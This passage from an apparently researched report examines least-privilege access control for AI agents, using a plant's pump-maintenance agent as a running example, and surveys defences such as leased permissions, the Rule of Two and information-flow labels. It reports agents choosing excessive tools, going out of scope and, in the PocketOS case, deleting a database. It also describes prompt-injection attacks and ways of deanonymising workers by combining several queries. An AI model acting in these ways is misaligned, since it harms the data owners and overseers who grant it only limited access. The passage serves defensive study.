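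The models failed 35.5 to 52.7 percent of the time when choosing skills and 45.2 to 66.6 percent of the time when choosing tools. The second range overstates how often they chose excessive tools, because it includes empty or unreadable answers and the scoring counts any tool outside the reference set as excessive, even a harmless one. For example, GPT-5.4 chose excessive tools less often than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (43.8 percent of cases against 58.8), but it failed more often overall because it left 22.8 percent of the requests without a usable answer.

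Failure rates varied widely with the kind of request. The models chose the wrong skill only 3.3 to 16.7 percent of the time when a request made the necessary access fairly clear, but failed 75.3 to 87.3 percent of the time when the wording hinted at a broader scope than the user needed. In the tool test, they failed at least 75 percent of the time when a broader tool required fewer details, for example because it didn't need a folder name. Similarly, Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that their coding agents went out of scope far more often when the user gave a range of tickets than when the user named the target.

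*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can decide what access a task needs before the task starts. Its benchmark, AuthBench (unrelated to PAuth's benchmark of the same name), gives a model a task and a computer's files. The model must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. The benchmark checks both that the policy leaves the task possible and that it doesn't expose sensitive files. An agent that could do this well would need fewer extra requests later, and a person or program could inspect the policy before the task started.

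All these tests assume that someone can identify the least powerful choice. FORTIS is designed so that each request has a single correct privilege level, but Xu showed that real permission tables sometimes offer several minimal grants with no single least one.

A system can also withhold powerful tools until the agent needs them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes software that reveals a risky tool only when it is a necessary next step and a trusted source has confirmed a stated condition. An agent summarising an email wouldn't get the tool for sending one, and an agent that had to reply would get it only after the user or a verification step had confirmed the recipient. In the paper's tests, planted instructions couldn't trigger tools that the software was withholding. The defence failed when text in an email could itself set the "recipient confirmed"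 flag.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed "elastic least privilege", in which an agent can stretch its access for a short time and then loses it again. The firmest limit in their design comes from the Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it reads untrusted input, such as text from strangers
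- it can access sensitive data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The rule makes sense because prompt injection can leak data only when all three are present. All three were present in the GitHub leak, and removing any one would have stopped it.

An agent with only two of the three properties can still do a lot of damage. One that reads strangers' text and can change things might delete a public project. At PocketOS no planted text was involved, so the agent had at most two of the properties when it deleted the database. The Rule of Two limits one kind of attack, so an organisation needs other rules to guard against mistakes.

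### How elastic least privilege works

Each agent has a baseline, the small set of permissions it always holds. A wider set, the envelope, contains everything the agent may request without its owner changing the policy. The organisation also sets a ceiling, a list of properties or combinations that no agent may have. The Rule of Two is one such limit, and a ban on deleting repositories could be another.

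The issuer, the component that issues credentials, grants extra access as a lease that expires automatically. In one example, a read lease lasts up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20, though the agent can give access back sooner. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that ends access when the work requiring it is finished, rather than after a set time. For example, an agent can open a second file when a change has to carry over into it, and the system revokes that access once this part of the job is done.

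Leases cost units from a budget. The price depends partly on power, for which Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also depends on how close the session is to the ceiling. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has, the issuer multiplies the price by

s = 1/(1 − φ)

With none of the three properties in the Rule of Two, φ = 0 and s = 1. With one, φ = 1/3 and s = 1.5. With two, φ = 2/3 and s = 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, but the issuer checks the ceiling first and refuses the request regardless of the budget.

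A session keeps its properties after the access that caused them ends. An agent that has read private data may still have it in memory, so it can't give up permission to read and then ask for permission to publish.

Repeated requests also raise the price. Each lease has a further factor h, which starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for every very recent request. An earlier request's effect halves every 30 minutes. The total price per minute is

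s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ)

where w is the power of each of the n leases. Because s applies to the whole sum, a new lease that brings the session closer to the ceiling makes every existing lease more expensive too.

The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. The issuer grants a request only if the budget has enough units for ten minutes at the new rate of use. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. If the agent keeps needing the same permission across tasks, the system suggests that the owner add it to the baseline. It also suggests removing permissions that the agent never uses.

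This firmly limits extra access even if an attacker controls the agent. Every lease uses at least its power in budget units per minute, and the budget can't go below zero. Starting from a full budget, the agent can use at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units in an hour unless the owner adds more. That is enough for at most 15 read leases held for the whole hour.

### Work orders for the pump agent

Suppose the plant's agent has P-101's vibration spectrum and bearing dimensions as its baseline, and that the plant has labelled neither as sensitive or untrusted. The price of the work orders then depends on which fields the agent requests:

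| Request | Properties in the session | s | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure codes only | None | 1 | 1 |
| Codes and technicians' names | Sensitive data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Codes, names and free-text notes | Sensitive data, untrusted input | 3 | 3 |
| Email to the supplier after reading the notes | All three | none | Refused |

The notes count as untrusted because they could contain a planted instruction. An agent that reads only the codes can still contact the supplier about a new bearing, but one that has read everything can't, even after it gives up its access to the work orders. The engineer would then have to place the order herself or give a checked part number to a separate session that never reads the notes.

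With the paper's sample values, the budget hardly matters here. Reading one pump's full work orders uses 3 units per minute, and the budget gains 5. If the agent requested the full work orders of ten pumps at once, the issuer would grant the first nine and send the tenth to the engineer, because ten minutes at the new rate would use about 638 units. By then, the agent could have copied nine pumps' records, since copying takes seconds. A limit on the number of records would suit this plant better than a per-minute rate.

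Parkinson and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In their simulation, a planted instruction makes a coding agent request one private repository after another. The agent gets eight, holding each for 11 to 18 minutes, before the budget runs out. The ceiling, rather than the budget, prevents the leak by blocking the agent from writing to a public repository. The rising deductions from the budget do help in one way, because the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a job that only involves summarising issues. Even a tired user might notice that, though nobody has tested this.

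### An untested proposal

Nobody has tested elastic least privilege as a whole. The simulation uses values that the researchers chose to make the behaviour visible, and it assumes an agent that takes prices into account. In that favourable case, the agent uses 93 units of its budget to fix a failing build, by reading first and requesting write access only for the last six minutes. Requesting both read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. The closest evidence that agents respond to such prices comes from the experiment with labelled tools, which had no budget or ceiling. The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools.

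The researchers acknowledge other problems. The amounts deducted from the budget for each access are arbitrary. The limit on total access holds for any positive amounts, but badly chosen ones could stop useful work or make the budget meaningless. An attacker could drain the budget so that the agent can't finish its job. A hijacked agent could also compare the amounts to find out which tables the plant considers sensitive.

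The ceiling works only if somebody labels the properties correctly. If nobody at the plant recorded that its work-order system emails a copy of each comment to an outside contractor, the issuer would treat commenting as an internal action, and an agent that had read the staff roster and a stranger's note could send names out of the plant. The issuer also has to control every credential the agent can reach. If an old script on the engineer's laptop contains a database password, the issuer can't count its use against the budget or withdraw it.

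## What permitted data can still reveal: vibration, combined queries and passed-on results

The agent can learn facts that the plant wants to withhold even if all the plant's labels are correct, the agent can't reach any stray passwords, and the gateway never makes a mistake. This is because permitted data often contains more than the agent asked for, and the agent can combine several harmless answers into a sensitive one.

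### Shaft speed from a vibration peak

The plant's original token let the agent read P-101's raw vibration data and bearing dimensions, but not its shaft speed. A pit on this bearing's outer ring causes 3.6 knocks per turn, so the bearing formula also works backwards. A peak at 90 Hz gives

f = 90 / 3.6 = 25 turns per second

This assumes that the outer ring is damaged, not the inner one. But no shaft is perfectly balanced, so a pump also shakes once per turn, and the raw spectrum usually has a peak at the shaft speed. If that peak is at 25 Hz, the agent can infer that the shaft turns 25 times per second, even if the pump is healthy.

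With fixed pipework, a centrifugal pump's flow is roughly proportional to its speed, so a drop from 25 to 20 turns a second means about a fifth less flow. This is only a hint about the production rate, because the pump may be circulating liquid or filling a tank.

Industrial companies had this problem before they had AI agents. Ulltveit-Moe, Nergaard and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Information Sharing in an Industrial Internet of Things*, interviewed managers and security staff in the process industry and equipment makers in oil and gas. In the process industry, data from a single device usually revealed little, but companies worried that outsiders who monitored enough devices could work out the process. Makers of drilling equipment wanted to monitor it for wear, but rig operators objected because the readings would reveal how they drilled. The makers kept the monitoring data from others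 because it revealed how their equipment worked. The paper reports these concerns but doesn't measure how much an outsider could infer.

### Experiments with 3D printers

Most of the measurements come from 3D printers, whose motors follow a path set by the design. *QuietPrint* (2026) describes older experiments in which researchers attached accelerometers to a printer's chassis and reconstructed the printed shapes from the vibrations.

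The most accurate recent attack, described in *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack on Additive Manufacturing* (2026), used sound and magnetic field recordings rather than vibration. Two smartphones made the recordings up to 60 cm from a printer. Software recovered 98.89 percent of the printer's commands from them, despite background noise and a second printer running in the same room. The result is weak evidence about P-101's accelerometer, which doesn't record magnetic fields.

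Yocam, Flack and colleagues (2026) provide a more useful comparison for the plant in *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers*. They separated the information in the vibration from the information in how long it lasted. They used 144 public recordings of two printers making 12 known objects, and trained a classifier to tell which object a printer was making.

| What the classifier received | Objects it identified correctly |
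|---|---|
| Length of the recording only | 63.89% |
| Vibration from the whole recording | 29.17% |
| Vibration from equal lengths of time | 22.22% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 8.33% |

The vibration carried some information about the shape. On recordings of the longer prints, cut to the same length, the classifier was right 45.83 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But using vibration and print time together never gave better results than using print time alone. Accuracy was 36.11 percent on one printer and 13.89 percent on the other, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the lower figure from chance. A classifier trained on one printer did no better than chance on the other. The researchers identified objects from a known list and didn't try to reconstruct an unknown design.

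A pump has no print head, so its vibration can't reveal the shape of a product. Machines that follow a programmed path, such as milling machines and robot arms, are more like a printer and may reveal more. The finding about time applies to almost any machine. If the plant's recipes take different lengths of time, someone with a list of recipes could recognise one from how long P-101 ran. This would probably work less well than it did for the printers, because the 12 objects' print times differed up to 96-fold and the recipes' run times are likely to differ less.

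The plant converts vibration to multiples of the shaft speed, which hides the speed itself. But if the gateway sends a timestamped spectrum every ten minutes, the agent can still tell when the pump started and stopped.

### Experiments with footsteps

Vibration can also identify people, at least in good conditions. In *Continual Person Identification using Footstep-Induced Floor Vibrations on Heterogeneous Floor Structures*, Dong and Noh (2025) placed four geophones (sensitive ground-vibration sensors) along a wooden platform and a concrete corridor. Twenty volunteers each walked across more than ten times at a natural pace. The software started with data from one person and added newcomers as they appeared. It had to tell ten people apart on each floor, and it was right 90 percent of the time on average.

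Most of the variation in the signals came from the floor and from where each foot landed, so Dong and Noh had to correct for both before the software could compare people's steps. Their sensors took 25,600 readings a second from a floor that was otherwise fairly quiet. An accelerometer on P-101 measures a running pump, which would drown out most footsteps, and several people may walk past it at once. When the pump stops, the sensor might pick up somebody working on it, but this experiment gives no reason to think its readings could identify that person. The time of the stop is a bigger risk to the plant's staff than the vibration readings are.

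### Identifying a worker from three sources

P-101 became noisy on 28 November. Suppose three sources contain the following about that day:

| Source | Contents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pump activity, from the vibration data | P-101 stopped from 02:10 to 02:50 | The reason and any names |
| Work orders, without names or notes | A lubrication job on P-101, closed on 28 November | The time and the mechanic |
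| Shift times | Jonas from midnight to 08:00, Mira and Tomas from 08:00 to 16:00, Ana from 16:00 to midnight | Who did which job |

The work order and the shift times narrow the possible mechanics to four, and the stop at 02:10 identifies Jonas. An agent with all three sources could report that Jonas greased the bearing, that he took 40 minutes, and that the noise started afterwards. The plant had removed names and free-text notes from the work orders to keep the agent from making such judgements about individuals.

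This would be harder with two mechanics on every night shift, but the agent could compare several jobs. If Jonas and Ana were on duty for one bad job and Jonas and Mira for another, only Jonas was there both times. This inference assumes that the same person did both jobs. It could also be wrong if mechanics swapped shifts or a contractor did the work, and Jonas might then be blamed for somebody else's mistake.

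The maintenance agent's ceiling excludes the shift roster, so it couldn't combine these facts alone. It could if a shift-planning agent told it who was on duty.

### Why checks on single calls miss this

The gateway compares each call with the policy. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the answers to three permitted calls. The name of the mechanic is a function of all three:

name = g(r₁, r₂, r₃)

No single call requests the name, so the gateway has nothing to refuse. Keeping a record of earlier calls would help only if someone had also given the gateway information about g.

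Designers of statistical databases have faced this problem for decades. Suppose a database gives average repair times but refuses to give any individual's. All six mechanics together average 42 minutes, and the five other than Jonas average 40. Jonas's average must then be 6 × 42 − 5 × 40 = 52 minutes. A database can guard against this by comparing each query with earlier ones, or by adding random noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues argue that these methods don't transfer directly to agents, because they were made for statistical queries on a fixed dataset, while an agent combines changing results from many tools in ordinary language.

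Their review sets out seven requirements for authorising agents and rates how well ten families of mechanisms meet each one. One requirement, a limit on aggregation, restricts what an agent may learn in total for a given task. It is the only requirement for which no family rates better than "partial". Information-flow control and tokens that record where data came from reach that level, while the other eight families have no coverage. Two of the reviewers based the ratings on their judgement of the literature they collected, so the ratings don't prove that no solution exists. But *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, also finds that controls on individual steps are least effective against disclosures that come from combining answers.

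Surapani and colleagues point out a trade-off in using agents to draw conclusions from several sources. An agent that is better at this will also derive more facts that none of the sources contained.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Even when each source goes to a separate agent, so that no agent holds enough to identify anybody, an attacker who questions several agents can identify people by combining the answers. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. In one of their examples, one agent knows customers' names, another knows which medical products each customer number bought, and a third knows about insurance claims. From the three agents' answers, the attacker learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one.

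The test had 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one that the agents were supposed to allow. The researchers compared three defences, using Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as the defending models:

| Defence | Sensitive queries blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons before it answers | 31–39% for Qwen3-32B and Gemini | 64–76% |
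| Each agent also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their query histories, and any one of them can block an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The attacker received a correct plan for combining the answers, so these results are close to a worst case. Even so, the best defences let through some sensitive queries and blocked many harmless tasks. Sharing histories also puts the answers that the plant wanted to keep apart into one record, which would need its own strict protection.

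Limits on each agent's output don't solve the problem either. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures leakage as mutual information, which is how much an agent's output reduces uncertainty about a secret. If Oᵢ is agent i's output and Sᵢ is its secret, a designer can require

I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

for every agent, where εᵢ is a chosen limit. The paper shows that a chain of agents can leak far more than these limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones pass on. At the plant, one agent might report a peak at 90 Hz without knowing the bearing, and another might report that the bearing produces 3.6 knocks per turn without seeing the signal. Neither report gives the speed, but anyone who receives both can divide.

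### Finding risky combinations in advance

An administrator could look for such combinations before the agents start work. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a graph of which agents can influence each other. Two agents are linked if they can exchange messages or if one can write something the other reads, but only if their permissions span distant parts of the organisation. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the permissions of every agent it can reach through these links.

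To measure the span, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree. If the smallest branch containing two resources starts at depth D, the distance between them is

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F runs from 1 for ordinary data to 2 for the most sensitive. Suppose pump data and work orders are both in the maintenance branch, at depth 1, and the shift roster is in the personnel branch, so that the two branches meet only at the top of the tree, at depth 0. The distance between pump data and the roster is at least 0.5. The distance between pump data and work orders is at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25. With a threshold of 0.4, the graph would warn the plant if the maintenance agent could write notes that the shift-planning agent reads.

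However, the method would not flag two agents that together hold the raw vibration data and the bearing dimensions, because both kinds of data belong to maintenance. The distance depends on the organisation's structure and on labels, and doesn't account for what the data can reveal in combination. Parisel's links also don't prove that information flows between two agents. The method therefore helps choose which pairs to examine, and its usefulness depends on a threshold that each organisation has to pick.

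### Sending less data from the sensor

The plant could keep the raw signal near the pump and release only a result. *Fog Computing as Privacy Enabler* (2019) describes an early version of this. The machine's manufacturer supplies the software that predicts maintenance, but the owner runs it on site, so the manufacturer never receives detailed production data. In the tested arrangement, each machine needed its own desktop-class computer. *Federated Learning for Autoencoder-based Condition Monitoring in the Industrial Internet of Things* (2022) describes a method in which several sites train models on their own vibration data and share the model parameters instead of the data.

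How much protection this gives depends on which features the plant releases. Yocam and colleagues found that simple measures of amplitude, such as the average strength of the vibration, carried the information about printed objects. Using only these measures, they identified 26.39 percent of the objects, while the dominant frequencies did no better than chance. A condition-monitoring sensor that computes its own features would often send such amplitude measures, so even a short summary may not be safe to release.

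A lower sampling rate takes fewer resources but works badly for P-101. A sensor that takes r readings a second can capture frequencies up to r/2. It needs more than 180 readings a second to capture the bearing's 90 Hz peak, but just over 50 are enough to show the shaft turning 25 times a second. Any rate that preserves the evidence of damage therefore also preserves the speed. The printer experiment also suggests that lowering the rate gives little protection, although its two recording set-ups differed in more than sampling rate. A phone that took about 200 readings a second identified 25.00 percent of the objects, and an attached accelerometer that took 500 identified 26.39 percent.

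### Coarser answers and query limits

The gateway could round the frequency of each peak. If it used bands 10 Hz wide, the agent would know only that the outer-ring peak was between 85 and 95 Hz, which would put the pump's speed between 23.6 and 26.4 turns a second. This would hide small speed adjustments, but the agent could still tell 25 turns a second from 20. To hide that difference, a band would have to cover 72 to 90 Hz, and the agent could then no longer distinguish faults whose peaks lie close together.

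Making the times coarser would interfere less with the agent's work. Ulltveit-Moe and colleagues suggest averaging sensor data before releasing it, so that outsiders can't infer how a process works. If the gateway released one averaged spectrum per day for P-101, the stop at 02:10 would no longer be visible, and the agent couldn't identify Jonas among the four mechanics. A forecast for the next 30 days rarely needs more than one spectrum a day, but the agent would find it harder to tell whether the noise began just before or just after the lubrication job. For the printers, Yocam and colleagues suggest disguising start and stop times with random delays and dummy print jobs, which would reduce output.

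Limits on queries could stop an agent from comparing many slightly different averages. The gateway might also refuse a second average if its group differed from the first group by only one mechanic. An agent could get around this by using several larger groups, or two agents could each request one average and compare them. The gateway would need to count queries across every agent working for the same person. An engineer with a difficult fault might reach the limit through legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues list these query budgets as one possible direction for research.

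### Filtering what a sub-agent receives

When one agent passes work to another, a filter can remove any information the second doesn't need. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework called AgentSandbox that does this. A permanent agent keeps the user's details and never contacts outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, and a "data minimiser" selects which details it receives. Other filters check its messages to outside services and its final answer. The system deletes the temporary agent when the task ends.

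The researchers tested the framework on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Averaged over the benchmark's four areas, the share of successful attacks fell from 44.35 to 4.34 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 82.00 percent of tasks with the framework and 83.81 percent without it. Completion fell more in the office tasks, from 77.5 to 70.0 percent.

These figures cover all the filters together and count attacks that planted instructions in tool results. They don't show how much data the minimiser withheld or whether it was the right data. At the plant, a minimiser could give the sub-agent that reads work orders only dates and failure codes, so that an attack on that sub-agent couldn't reach the vibration data. But the main agent collects the results from every sub-agent and can still combine them.

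### Labels that stay with data

All these measures act before the agent has the data. Information-flow control instead attaches a label to each piece of data and copies the label to anything derived from that data. When the agent tries to send a result somewhere, an enforcement point compares the label with the destination.

A label can be as simple as "secret" or "public", or it can list who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that when data with two such lists is combined, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the engineer, the supervisor and the pump's supplier may all read P-101's activity and work orders, while only the supervisor and the personnel office may read shift times. Anything the agent derives from all three may then go only to

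{engineer, supervisor, supplier} ∩ {supervisor, personnel office} = {supervisor}

The system would stop the agent from telling the engineer or the supplier that Jonas did the job, even though nobody had foreseen this inference.

It wouldn't protect the shaft speed. The engineer and the supplier may read both the raw vibration and the bearing dimensions, so they may also read anything derived from the two, including the speed. The combination is more sensitive than either part, but the label stays the same. This is a good reason for the "partial" rating in the review by Surapani and colleagues.

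### How CaMeL, FIDES and SAMOS use labels

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that tracks values through a program, writes that program before the agent reads any untrusted text. Text in an email can therefore change a value but can't add a step. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL and a related system, ELBA, against 105 attacks from AgentDojo. No attack succeeded with any model, even when the researchers switched off the rules about where data could go. Fixing the program in advance appears to have drawbacks, since CaMeL had a low completion rate and a long running time in the ToolFence comparison.

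FIDES, a Microsoft design by Costa and colleagues, lets the agent choose each call as it goes. If a tool result would give the whole conversation a more restrictive label, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model with no tools read the contents and return an answer in a fixed format. At the plant, that model could read the technicians' notes and return only a yes or no on whether they mention grease.

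With suitable rules enforced, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. It also completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. With the checks off, the extra work of hiding and revealing data made FIDES complete 6.3 percent fewer tasks than the basic agent. Unlike CaMeL in the test above, FIDES gave no reliable protection without its checks.

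*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, which needs fewer changes because it runs in a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. Developers or administrators label each tool "high" or "low" according to the confidentiality of what it reads and writes, and the gateway tracks the level of the whole session. In a case study of the GitHub leak, the agent read a public issue, which set the session to low, and SAMOS then refused its attempt to open a private repository. The paper reports no benchmark results, so it isn't clear how much ordinary work the rule would block. A user who wanted to compare a public bug report with private code would need two sessions.

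One GitHub tool can read both public and private files, so a single label on the tool isn't enough. Ntousakis suggests splitting the tool in two or having it report each file's confidentiality. He acknowledges that people have to write the labels by hand and that two levels may be too few. If the plant labelled the roster high and everything else low, SAMOS could keep shift times out of a session about P-101, but it would still treat the vibration data and the bearing dimensions as equally harmless.

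### When a label has to come off

Labels that only become stricter eventually block useful answers. If the gateway uses the secret shaft speed to work out whether the bearing will last 30 days, the answer inherits the speed's label, and the engineer can't read it unless a rule relaxes that label. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists such rules as an open problem, along with the extra running time of many tracking systems.

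FIDES lets a rule depend on an answer's type, so the plant could release a yes or no but not a number. The plant would still have to limit how many questions it answers, as with the agent's estimates of the bearing's remaining life.

The plant can also ban particular combinations, such as using both pump activity and shift times in one task, but somebody has to think of each combination first. With 20 sources, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, most of them harmless. These rules also can't cover what people already know. If the engineer remembers that Jonas was on duty that night, she can connect him to the stoppage once the agent tells her when the pump stopped.
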